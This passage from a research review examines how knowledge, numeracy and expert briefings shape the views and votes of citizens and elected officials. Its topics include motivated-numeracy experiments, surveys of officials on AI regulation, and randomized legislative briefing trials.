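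Another limitation is that the survey questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not let respondents distinguish what scientists think from what they personally believed. A fundamentalist with a biology degree might know the scientific account well and still answer "false". The wide gap among educated people would then reflect whether they accept the science, not how well they understand it.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

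"Motivated numeracy" is the idea that people who are good with numbers use this skill selectively, to reach conclusions that suit their politics. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested it on 1,111 US adults. They first measured participants' numeracy and political outlook, and then showed each of them one invented study. Some read about a skin cream and whether patients' rashes got better or worse. Others read about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and whether crime went up or down. One version of the gun study had these results:

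| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which contains the answer. Crime rose in a smaller share of cities with a ban than without one, so the data support the ban. But most people take a shortcut. Some compare 223 with 75 and notice that crime usually rose in cities with a ban, and others compare 223 with 107. Both comparisons wrongly suggest that the ban increased crime. To get the right answer, a person has to work out the proportion in each row.

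In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings but kept the same numbers, so the correct answer was that the ban was associated with more crime. They did the same with the skin cream data. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four versions.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, more numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% answered correctly. When the problem was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did, and people were more likely to find the correct answer when it supported their political side. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

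The proposed explanation is that numerate people check the numbers only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of gun control, both numerate, see the table above, which seems at first to show that the ban increased crime. The supporter dislikes that answer, works out the proportions and finds the correct one, while the opponent likes it and doesn't check. A supporter with poor numeracy may also dislike the first answer but be unable to find what is wrong with it.

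The experiment was not conclusive. The 20-point difference between the two advantages had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. Only about 110 people were in the top tenth for numeracy, and the researchers divided them among four versions. The design also had the weakness that Tappin and colleagues identified in similar experiments, because a result that suits someone's party usually also fits what that person already believed.

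### Attempts to replicate it

Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that numeracy makes political bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, confirmed the effect; six did not, and three had mixed results.

Kahan and Peters argued that the replications might have failed because their samples were small and did not represent the US public. A guest post from the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether one early failure was a convincing replication, since that study's main purpose was to test a way of reducing bias.

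Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* reports an experiment on immigration with 746 people, far fewer than planned. Its abstract reports that the motivated numeracy effect was reproduced, but also that there was no evidence that highly numerate participants were more polarized. Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failed replication, which seems right if the question is whether numeracy increases polarization.

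Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own experiment to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality representative panel of Americans, after one of the original researchers agreed the panel was suitable. Participants saw the numbers from the original study, applied to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

Participants again showed political bias. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, or about 8 points after controlling for their earlier beliefs about the topic. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the advantage of a politically welcome answer was larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the rest (2 points),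 although the difference was not statistically significant.

This is the strongest test so far, and smaller studies partly support its result. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that more numerate people were less biased overall, and that numeracy did not strengthen the link between people's attitudes and the direction of their errors. In an experiment with 1,000 US adults recruited online, Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, did not find motivated numeracy when they grouped people by political identity, but did when they grouped them by their earlier opinion of gun control. This may mean that numerate people defend what they already think more than they defend their party. Distrusting a surprising result is not necessarily a mistake, as the reactor example showed.

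Yu and Opfer also showed participants the same data on number lines, with one line of equal length for each row and the two outcomes in different colors. The lines let people see the proportions without doing arithmetic. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, and the improvement did not depend on whether the data suited a participant's politics. People who prepare briefings for officials could use this result, since changing a chart is easier than improving the reader's numeracy.

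The surveys still show that educated Americans disagree more about climate change and evolution than less educated Americans do, but the failed replications make it less likely that better reasoning skills cause the disagreement. Drummond and Fischhoff's other two explanations, overconfidence and better knowledge of where one's group stands, remain possible.

### What happens when researchers teach people

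Climate change is a hard test for teaching because Americans were already divided over it. In seven experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works. Greenhouse gases let visible sunlight through to warm the Earth's surface, which gives off the energy as infrared light. The gases absorb infrared light, so the energy takes longer to escape and the planet warms.

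Lessons of 2 to 45 minutes on the mechanism of global warming produced lasting gains in understanding. They also made both conservatives and liberals more likely to accept that global warming is happening. Seven well-chosen statistics had a similar effect on acceptance. None of the experiments produced polarization.

Another of the experiments, however, used misleading statistics, and these reduced acceptance. People responded to the information they received whether or not it was fair, so their views moved toward the scientific consensus only when the information supported it. An official could respond just as readily to a one-sided briefing from a manufacturer.

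The studies measured different things, which may be why these results seem to contradict the 2012 survey. None of the survey's eight science questions was about climate change, so someone could answer them all correctly without knowing how greenhouse gases work. High scorers had also spent years choosing their own newspapers and friends, while participants in the experiments received information chosen by someone else. Accepting that warming is happening is also a different judgment from rating how dangerous it is.

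GM food had no comparable political divide. In 2019, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported that knowledge of GM technology predicted attitudes to GM food better than general science knowledge did, in line with the earlier finding by Allum and colleagues. McPhetres's team then taught students the basic science of genetic modification over five weeks. The students became more positive about GM food and more willing to eat it, and they rated it as less risky.

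Both sets of experiments support the deficit model's claim about change more strongly than any survey could. But people in a study usually hear from one source and face no pressure to defend a position. A legislator is likely to hear from industry and campaigners as well, often after taking a public position.

### Confidence without knowledge

Teaching works only if people are willing to learn, and those who know the least may not think they need to. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked a representative sample of US adults how well they understood GM food, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the better they thought they understood it and the lower they scored. Among the strongest opponents, those who rated their understanding highest tended to do worse on the test. Among people with moderate views, higher self-ratings went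 with higher scores, as would be expected.

Fernbach and colleagues found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering. They did not find the pattern for climate change, perhaps because people's views on it depend more on their political groups than on how well they think they understand the science.

Strong supporters can be overconfident too. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) propose in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* that the more people believe they understand the science, the more confident they are in accepting or rejecting it. They also found that most opponents of GM technology were not hostile to technology in general.

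This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask officials to rate their own expertise. It also suggests a problem with optional briefings, because a legislator who strongly opposes a technology and feels well informed has little reason to attend.

### AI literacy

Research on AI shows that knowledge can affect fear and enthusiasm differently. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compared people's knowledge of AI with their interest in using it. In data from several countries and in six further studies, people who knew less were usually more interested, though most people expected the opposite.

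People with low AI literacy were more enthusiastic about AI, even though they tended to see it as less capable and less ethical, and to be more afraid of its effects on humanity. Tully and colleagues attribute this enthusiasm to a sense of magic. A poem written by a machine amazes someone who doesn't know how the machine does it, but seems more ordinary to someone who knows that it learned patterns from large amounts of text. The difference in enthusiasm did not extend to tasks that seem less distinctively human, such as analyzing test results.

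Whether AI literacy "raises concern" depends on what people are asked. In these studies, people with higher AI literacy feared AI less but were also less eager to use it. If the same were true of officials, those who learned more about AI might worry less about catastrophe but be more reluctant to let an AI system assess benefit claims. A survey with a single question about support for AI would not distinguish between these attitudes.

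AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults. This gap does not show that teaching citizens about AI would make them as optimistic as the experts, because many of the experts earn their living from AI, and people who were hopeful about it may have been more likely to enter the field.

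### Predicting convergence or polarization

Among people whom researchers have not taught anything, the best predictor of polarization is whether political or religious groups have publicly taken sides on a topic. This predicts how the results for climate change and evolution differ from those for GM food better than how controversial or frightening each topic is. Drummond and Fischhoff's data are from 2006 and 2010, and groups can take sides later. A technology that divides nobody today may divide the parties after one election campaign. On nuclear power, the partisan gap widens with knowledge even though both sides become less worried.

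People's views seem more likely to converge when what they learn directly addresses their worry. A lesson on genes can remove the fear that eating modified DNA is unusual, because all food from plants and animals contains DNA. General science education is a poor substitute, which may be why its correlation with attitudes to GM food is close to zero.

The evidence on teaching covers fewer topics but is better at showing cause and effect. So far, it does not show that teaching backfires when a topic is politically divisive. Surveys find that educated Americans are polarized over climate change, but short lessons on it moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction. A partisan gap among well-informed legislators would therefore be a poor reason to cancel a briefing, since the gap could reflect how they chose their sources over many years.

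## How elected officials respond to expert findings in surveys

Elected officials might handle evidence better than the public because reading reports is part of their job and their mistakes can harm the people they represent. But they might handle it worse because most of them hold firmer political views than the average citizen and have campaigned on those views. Experiments on students and voters cannot show which influence is stronger, so several researchers have run survey experiments on politicians, mostly in local and state government, where there are enough of them to divide into groups.

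### One sentence from the experts

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States about three policies: bans on GM food, needle exchanges (which give drug users clean syringes to limit the spread of HIV) and rent control. Some respondents read a single sentence about what experts had found. Lee compared their answers with those of respondents who had not read it, and also compared individual respondents' answers before and after they read it.

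The findings moved respondents' beliefs and policy preferences toward the experts' view. The shift in preferences is more surprising, because people often accept a fact without changing their opinion of the policy.

Lee chose the issues so that neither party would welcome all the findings. Evidence supporting needle exchanges is awkward for many Republicans, and economists' criticism of rent control is awkward for many Democrats. Officials shifted their views toward those of the experts whether or not the findings suited their party.

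This lack of a reaction against unwelcome findings is normal. Early research suggested that corrections can "backfire" by strengthening false beliefs. Nyhan (2021) argues in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that later research and media coverage exaggerated this finding. Corrections typically make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

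Lee's sentence told officials what experts conclude, not how the technology works. The experiment therefore measured trust in experts more than technical understanding.

### Reading a table of figures

Danish politicians did much worse when they had to work out the answer themselves. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councilors to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 took part. Some saw invented counts of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and were asked which school performed better. As in the American motivated numeracy experiment, they needed to compare proportions rather than raw counts, which would show that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. Other councilors were given the same kind of problem about road maintenance.

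In some versions, the two suppliers had neutral names, such as "school A" and "school B". Between 73% and 77% of councilors answered correctly, and their political views made no significant difference. In other versions, one supplier was public and the other private, a choice long disputed in Danish politics. When the figures fully suited councilors' views on private provision, 84% to 98% answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% when the figures flatly contradicted those views. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias.

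A third experiment tested whether more evidence would make councilors more accurate. They compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using figures for one, three or five types of treatment. In each version, one provider did better on every treatment, by about 83% to 75%. Baekgaard and colleagues expected the longer tables to make councilors more likely to accept the right answer even when they disliked it. But in the version where the private provider did better, the difference in accuracy between councilors who liked the answer and those who disliked it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points.

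The gap between the two groups grew mostly because councilors who liked the answer got better at finding it when given more figures. Those who disliked it did about as badly with five rows of figures as with one. In the version where the public provider did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the growth was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra figures fail to persuade opponents than that they make opponents more opposed.

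Guessing is another possible explanation for these errors, besides directional reasoning. The survey had no "don't know" option, so councilors who could not do the calculation had to guess. If half of all councilors could do it and the rest guessed at random, 75% would be right, which matches the result for suppliers with neutral names. If the guessers instead relied on their general opinion of public and private suppliers, all councilors would be right when the figures matched their opinion, and 50% would be right when they did not. Most of the bias could arise this way without anyone understanding the figures and rejecting them. Baekgaard and colleagues acknowledge that a mental shortcut of this kind, motivated reasoning or a mix of the two could explain their results, but they point out that politicians' attitudes bias their reading of the figures in each case.

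A briefing that states the percentages should help a great deal if councilors are guessing, but if they are protecting their opinions, they will probably find another reason to dismiss the result.

### Asking politicians to justify their answers

One proposed remedy for biased reasoning is to make people justify their judgments. In earlier studies, members of the public who expected to do so usually thought more carefully. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2024) tested this on 889 Danish councilors and 2,109 members of the public. Participants compared satisfaction with a public and a private provider of elder care. Some learned beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with their answer.

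The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers among people whose views the figures most strongly contradicted or supported.

| | Unwelcome figures | Welcome figures | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians, justification | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, justification | 47% | 81% | 34 |

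Having to justify their answers made politicians more biased. It seems to have made the public less biased, although that change narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two groups' responses to the requirement was significant. When they didn't have to justify their answers, politicians were more accurate than the public, especially when the figures were unwelcome.

In a separate experiment with 718 councilors, those who had to justify their answer looked at the information for 29 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the others. They apparently used some of the extra time to come up with arguments for what they already thought.

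Politicians may learn this behavior in office. The requirement to give reasons had no effect on councilors who had first won a seat a year earlier, and the whole increase in bias came from those with at least five years in office. The experienced councilors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often turned to other matters, such as staff training, when they didn't. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to defend their positions when asked for reasons because voters punish inconsistency.

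Among the public, it was those most interested in politics who became less biased when they had to give reasons. This counts against the simpler explanation that officials respond differently because people who enter politics care more about it. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need testing on new samples. The two Danish papers are not fully independent, because both drew on the same population of councilors in the same weeks of 2014, and many of the same people probably answered both sets of questions.

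The finding fits Little and Nunnari's speculation that people who argue for a living are especially prone to motivated reasoning. It also raises doubt about whether public hearings change members' minds, because members defend their own positions while questioning experts. Private briefings might change more minds, but the Danish experiments did not compare briefings with hearings.

### More accurate but equally divided

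Experiments measure the effect of new information, but not how much officials already know. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked US government officials and members of the public the same factual questions and scored their answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most accurate. The table gives the average scores for six of the ten questions.

| Question about | Public | Officials |
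|---|---|---|
| Safety of GM food | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Needle exchanges | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Climate change | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Voter fraud | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Health care spending | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| National unemployment | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Officials scored higher than the public on all ten questions, and the gap was largest on GM food. But Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about the facts at least as much as Democrats and Republicans in the public did.

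Officials can be more accurate than voters without the gap between parties changing, if officials in both parties are better informed than their voters by about the same amount. For example, if 40% of one party's voters and 70% of the other's know that a technology is safe, and the figures for the parties' officials are 55% and 85%, the officials know more on average but the parties are still 30 points apart. This pattern supports convergence toward the expert view, but it doesn't support the hope that better-informed politicians will stop disputing facts or the fear that knowledge must widen the gap.

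The comparison cannot show why officials know more. Their work may teach them, or voters may tend to elect people who already follow public affairs.

### Biases that have nothing to do with party

Some errors in handling evidence are unrelated to party. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers and development professionals at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Participants estimated how well an aid program would work, then saw results from an evaluation. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse.

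The participants also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, a bias Vivalt and Coville call "variance neglect". Suppose one study puts the yearly chance of a chemical leak between 1% and 3%, and another puts it between 0.1% and 20%. The second study should change an official's estimate much less, but an official with this bias would treat the two almost alike. Teaching officials to read a margin of error might correct the problem. It is less certain whether officials also react too weakly to bad news about a technology's safety, since the experiments concerned the benefits of aid.

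Training in statistics would probably not remove other biases. In experiments that Lior Sheffer and colleagues published in 2018, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as other citizens to several common errors. They were more inclined to continue with a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer whichever policy the researchers described as the existing one. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

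The sunk-cost fallacy and status quo bias affect how officials get from a risk estimate to a decision. An official could accurately estimate the danger of a half-built reactor and still vote to finish it because the government has already spent billions. The same official might keep an outdated ban only because it is already law.

### Why the results differ

The American and Danish experiments measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Lee tested whether information changed officials' answers by comparing those who received it with those who did not. Baekgaard and colleagues gave everyone figures and tested whether people with opposing views read them equally well. Officials could change their answers in response to information and still read it differently depending on their views. If a briefing raised agreement with experts by 10 points in both parties, Lee's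 method would detect the increase, but a comparison of the parties afterwards would find them as divided as before.

The tasks also differed. Lee's respondents only had to believe a conclusion, while the Danish councilors had to reach one by calculating proportions from raw counts. The Danish task is closer to technical understanding, which includes the ability to follow quantitative evidence, and politicians' prior views biased their judgments most on that task. Neither experiment involved teaching participants how a technology works.

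The strength of prior views probably matters too. A person who is 99% sure of something should still be 96% sure after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. Danish councilors regularly decide whether to hire private companies for public services, and about a quarter of Baekgaard's sample expressed the strongest possible preference for public provision. Few American officials will ever vote on a ban on GM food, so fewer of them probably have a settled opinion.

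Partisan conflict does not by itself explain whether officials accept unwelcome findings. Officials accepted such findings on needle exchanges and rent control, which divide the American parties. Danish councilors misread unwelcome figures about road maintenance as well as schools, although roads are much less political there. No experiment has varied the task, the strength of prior views and the degree of partisan conflict separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

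If weak prior views make officials receptive to expert findings, officials should be easiest to inform when a technology is new. Surveys about AI are a partial test of this, because they began before most American politicians had taken a public position on AI.

### What local officials thought about AI

An early survey found that officials who used AI were more supportive of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, analyzed responses from 690 local US officials in October 2020 and scored each official's experience with AI from 0 to 3. Each additional point was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for self-driving cars on a five-point scale, and with a slightly smaller difference in support for surgery by autonomous machines.

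Experience also predicted support for using AI in disaster planning, emergency calls and three of the seven other uses in the survey. It did not significantly predict support for AI in prison sentencing or the use of military force.

This is weak evidence about technical understanding. The experience score combined using AI at home or work with using services such as Netflix, whose algorithms recommend films, so an official could score a point just by using a streaming service. People who like new technology may also be more likely both to use AI and to approve of it.

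Officials with no AI experience made up 40% of the sample but half of those who said in their written explanations that they needed more information about self-driving cars. Officials with the most experience were more likely to discuss law, regulation and politics, and less likely to mention the cars' technical reliability. Familiarity with AI may change which problems officials think about as well as how much they support a technology.

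Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The answers reflect officials' views at a time when they had seen only AI systems much weaker than today's.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All: government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
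| Democrats: government should regulate AI | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans: government should regulate AI | 43% | 68% |
| All: AI's effects up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| All: AI's effects up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

In one year, officials became much more pessimistic about AI and more willing to regulate it, and the gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 points to 16. One would expect roughly this pattern if officials with few settled views had received the same alarming news. But officials were not randomly assigned to learn about ChatGPT, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Officials may also have followed changes in public opinion without learning anything about the technology.

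About half of the officials (52%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. Self-ratings like these can mislead, as the research on opponents of GM food showed. Officials with more education were more worried about surveillance than the rest and more optimistic about innovation, but less worried that AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

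Democratic and Republican local officials in Hatz's survey held similar views on most of AI's likely harms and benefits but differed more about what government should do. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found much the same in state legislatures. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices (about 2%). Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the Democratic percentages could be off by 15 points in either direction.

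Among those who answered, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and nearly everyone wanted AI to be managed carefully. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser government oversight. If this pattern is typical, a briefing that only changed legislators' risk estimates would leave much of the parties' disagreement in place.

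Legislators disagreed along party lines about the risks of AI when it touched an existing political dispute. The parties had argued about policing for decades, and 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Neither party had a traditional position on self-driving cars, and the figures there were closer, at 28% and 31%.

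Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed, and found that how a problem was described could determine whether the parties split over it. In 2019, an Idaho legislator proposed a bill requiring proof that the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and nobody could say with confidence how to prove that an algorithm was unbiased. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the algorithms to public inspection, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

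In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. No academics testified, and insurance companies opposed the bill while consumer and civil rights groups supported it. A year later, six academics testified for stricter rules on the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans voted for the bill. The academics may have helped win those votes, but the second bill also restricted government rather than private insurers, and police organizations did not unite against it.

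Jacobson and colleagues expect this kind of cooperation to become harder as AI companies lobby more effectively and the parties settle on positions. A state legislator who first studies AI after that point may resemble the experienced Danish councilors, who already had a position to defend when they saw the figures.

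## Expert briefings in working legislatures

The experiments described so far measured what politicians told researchers. In a few others, researchers gave information to randomly chosen serving politicians and then checked what those politicians signed, voted for or put into practice.

### A randomized experiment with staff briefings

The political scientist Adam Zelizer spent two years inside a US state legislature, which he does not name. He worked as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. The legislators were part-time and had few staff. They also lacked two common sources of information about veterans' bills, because the legislature had no committee on veterans' affairs and none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans.

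The experiment in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) covered 16 veterans' bills and 76 legislators, about three-quarters of the lower house. Zelizer briefed each legislator on four of the bills, chosen at random, for a total of 304 briefings. Each legislator's other twelve bills, 912 cases in all, served as the comparison, so legislators who sign far more bills than others did not skew it.

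In one-on-one meetings with legislators over about three weeks, Zelizer went through a one-page report on each of the four bills. One report concerned a state scholarship that ends after a student has taken a certain number of credits. Military officer training counted toward the limit, which could cost trainees two semesters of funding. The bill would exempt those courses, at a cost to the state of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

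He then counted cosponsors, the legislators who publicly add their names to a bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills covered in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points.

One bill contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of the bill. Briefed legislators supported it less than legislators who were not briefed. The table compares this bill with the other bills. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

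| | Not briefed | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bills: cosponsored | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Flawed bill: cosponsored | 78% | 62% |
| Flawed bill: voted in favor | 93% | 76% |
| Other 15 bills: cosponsored | 3.6% | 9.9% |

Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators considered a bill's quality. But the sponsor removed the error after the briefings and before the vote, so the legislators who held back may have been reacting to a fault that no longer existed. A single briefing on a fast-changing technology could similarly leave officials with outdated information. The result is tentative because only 21 legislators had a briefing on this bill and Zelizer singled it out after seeing what happened to it.

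The flawed bill was by far the most popular, drawing nearly half of the cosponsorships in the experiment. Zelizer's summary that briefings raised cosponsorship by more than 60% therefore understates their relative effect on an ordinary bill. Briefings nearly tripled cosponsorship of the other fifteen bills, from a very low base.

The briefings might have worked only by reminding legislators that a bill existed. Zelizer tested this by comparing bills that reached the floor with bills that did not. Everyone hears about a bill that reaches the floor, so a mere reminder should make little difference there. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for those that did not (5.2 points), but only six bills reached the floor, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

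None of these bills was about technology or required scientific knowledge to understand. The briefings explained costs and legal changes, not how a machine or a chemical fails. Zelizer also chose an issue with hardly any opponents. The experiment is good evidence that a short briefing can change what legislators do publicly when they know little about a bill and have no position to defend. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive law.

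### Did the information polarize legislators?

The briefings increased cosponsorship mainly among legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. Zelizer estimated this inclination from how often a legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Briefings roughly doubled cosponsorship among legislators with an average inclination, from 5.1% to 10.7%, but made little difference among the least inclined. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect, because it is statistically significant when inclination is estimated from other bills in the same session but not when it is estimated from the previous session's bills, a method that leaves out first-term members.

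Zelizer concludes that information caused polarization because likely supporters signed while unlikely ones did not, which moved their public positions apart. He suggests that a lack of information may limit polarization in legislatures.

A decision threshold can produce the same pattern when private judgments are converging. Suppose legislators privately rate a bill from 0 to 100 and cosponsor it only if their rating reaches 70. The figures below are invented.

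| | Rating before briefing | Rating after briefing | Cosponsors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely supporter | 65 | 75 | Yes |
| Undecided | 45 | 55 | No |
| Skeptic | 20 | 40 | No |

The briefing moves the skeptic twice as far as the likely supporter, and the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 35. But only the likely supporter signs on as a cosponsor, so someone who looked at the list of cosponsors would think the briefing had persuaded only likely supporters.

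Zelizer offers a version of this explanation, in which a briefing makes a bill more attractive to everyone by the same amount but changes the decision only of those who were already close to signing. His claim about polarization is therefore reasonable for public positions, but it can't be extended to beliefs because he did not ask legislators what they privately thought of the bills. There is also no good evidence that skeptics turned against the bills. For legislators with no record of supporting a bill's sponsor, the estimated effect was slightly negative, but well within the range that chance would produce. Asking legislators to rate each bill privately before and after the briefing would show whether their judgments had also diverged.

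Another of Zelizer's experiments found that discussion reduced polarization. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at their meetings. Support for those bills rose, especially among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Legislators normally support the other party's bills less than their ideological distance from the sponsor would predict, perhaps because they are less sure what is in them. Discussion almost eliminated this gap. The experiment is only loosely comparable with the briefings, since the bills were different and a discussion among colleagues offers more than facts.

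### Copying a briefed colleague

Most legislators in this state share office suites, often with friends or with members from neighboring districts. Zelizer repeated the briefing experiment the following year and combined the results to see whether briefing one legislator affected officemates. Having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as getting the briefing oneself. The effect appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for those that died in committee, as one would expect if legislators ask around only when they have to vote.

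The data cannot show whether the officemate explained the bill or the legislator simply copied a signature. Copying can be sensible, because a legislator who follows a well-informed colleague with similar values may vote much as they would have after studying the bill. But copying also means that an expert briefing on chemical safety, for example, can change the vote of a legislator who has learned no chemistry.

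Two earlier experiments found no such influence. One of them used the lottery that assigns offices in the US Congress, so legislators had not chosen their neighbors. That could explain the difference, since people probably take advice more readily from friends than from office neighbors.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

A briefing's effect may also depend on who gives it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in 2016 in the same Southern legislature, with 81 legislators and 16 veterans' bills. They randomly assigned some legislators to a Veterans Caucus staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. Both gave the same information. Legislators supported 26.7% of bills when the staffer briefed them, 13.5% when the advocate did, and 16.3% when they received no briefing.

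Part of the staffer's apparent success was due to chance, because two popular bills came up unusually often in his briefings. Adjusted for this, his effect was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, and the advocate's was −1.2 points. The gap between them is about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7, so the experiment does not establish that legislators believed the staffer more. Camp and colleagues do interpret it that way, partly because the staffer's effect was close to the one Zelizer had found a year earlier.

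Their other three experiments took place in a Northern state whose legislators are well paid and meet all year. Lobbyists for colleges sent research summaries on education funding to randomly chosen legislators and asked them to tweet their support. The summaries had no detectable effect. But no more than 3.4% of any group tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody did, so these tests could have detected only a large effect.

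It is reasonable to expect lobbyists to be less persuasive, because a college lobbyist, like the reactor manufacturer's consultants in the earlier example, will present favorable facts whether or not the program is worth the money. Legislators may also be tired of appeals. Camp and colleagues mention an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking a staff member to dinner, but not by meeting in the capitol building.

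### Research for Congress

In 2021, Crowley, Scott and colleagues reported what they believe is the first randomized trial of a program to increase the use of research in the US Congress (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). The trial involved 96 congressional offices and concerned child and family policy. Trained staff asked each office in the program what it needed to know, then matched it with researchers who met the office's staff and could supply fact sheets or comment on draft bills. Control offices received publicly available research materials.

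Over the next six months, 23% more offices in the program than in the control group introduced a bill that used research evidence. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the program seems to have changed what the bills contained.

The researchers looked for signs of research use, such as references to studies, statistics and calls for new research. A bill could therefore count for ordering a study, or for citing one even if the bill was poor. The trial does not show that the bills moved closer to what specialists recommend.

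In a survey of the offices' staff, those in the program valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues. They did not value it more as a direct basis for decisions, or as a way to justify or attack existing proposals. Crowley and colleagues welcome the last result, since many researchers dislike this use of their work. That result relies on staff reporting their own motives, however, and few people would admit to looking for studies that support what they have already decided.

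### Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether information given to officials affected the policies they put into practice. Their experiment involved 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention. They randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which several studies had found effective. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

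The researchers asked municipal officials 15 to 24 months later whether they sent such letters. In municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Since fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, the invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points. The 4-point figure is useful for planning voluntary briefings, because many of the people invited will not attend.

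The session may have worked by drawing mayors' attention to unpaid taxes rather than by teaching them what the studies found. If so, the mayors might have tried other ways of collecting taxes, but the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might also have worked.

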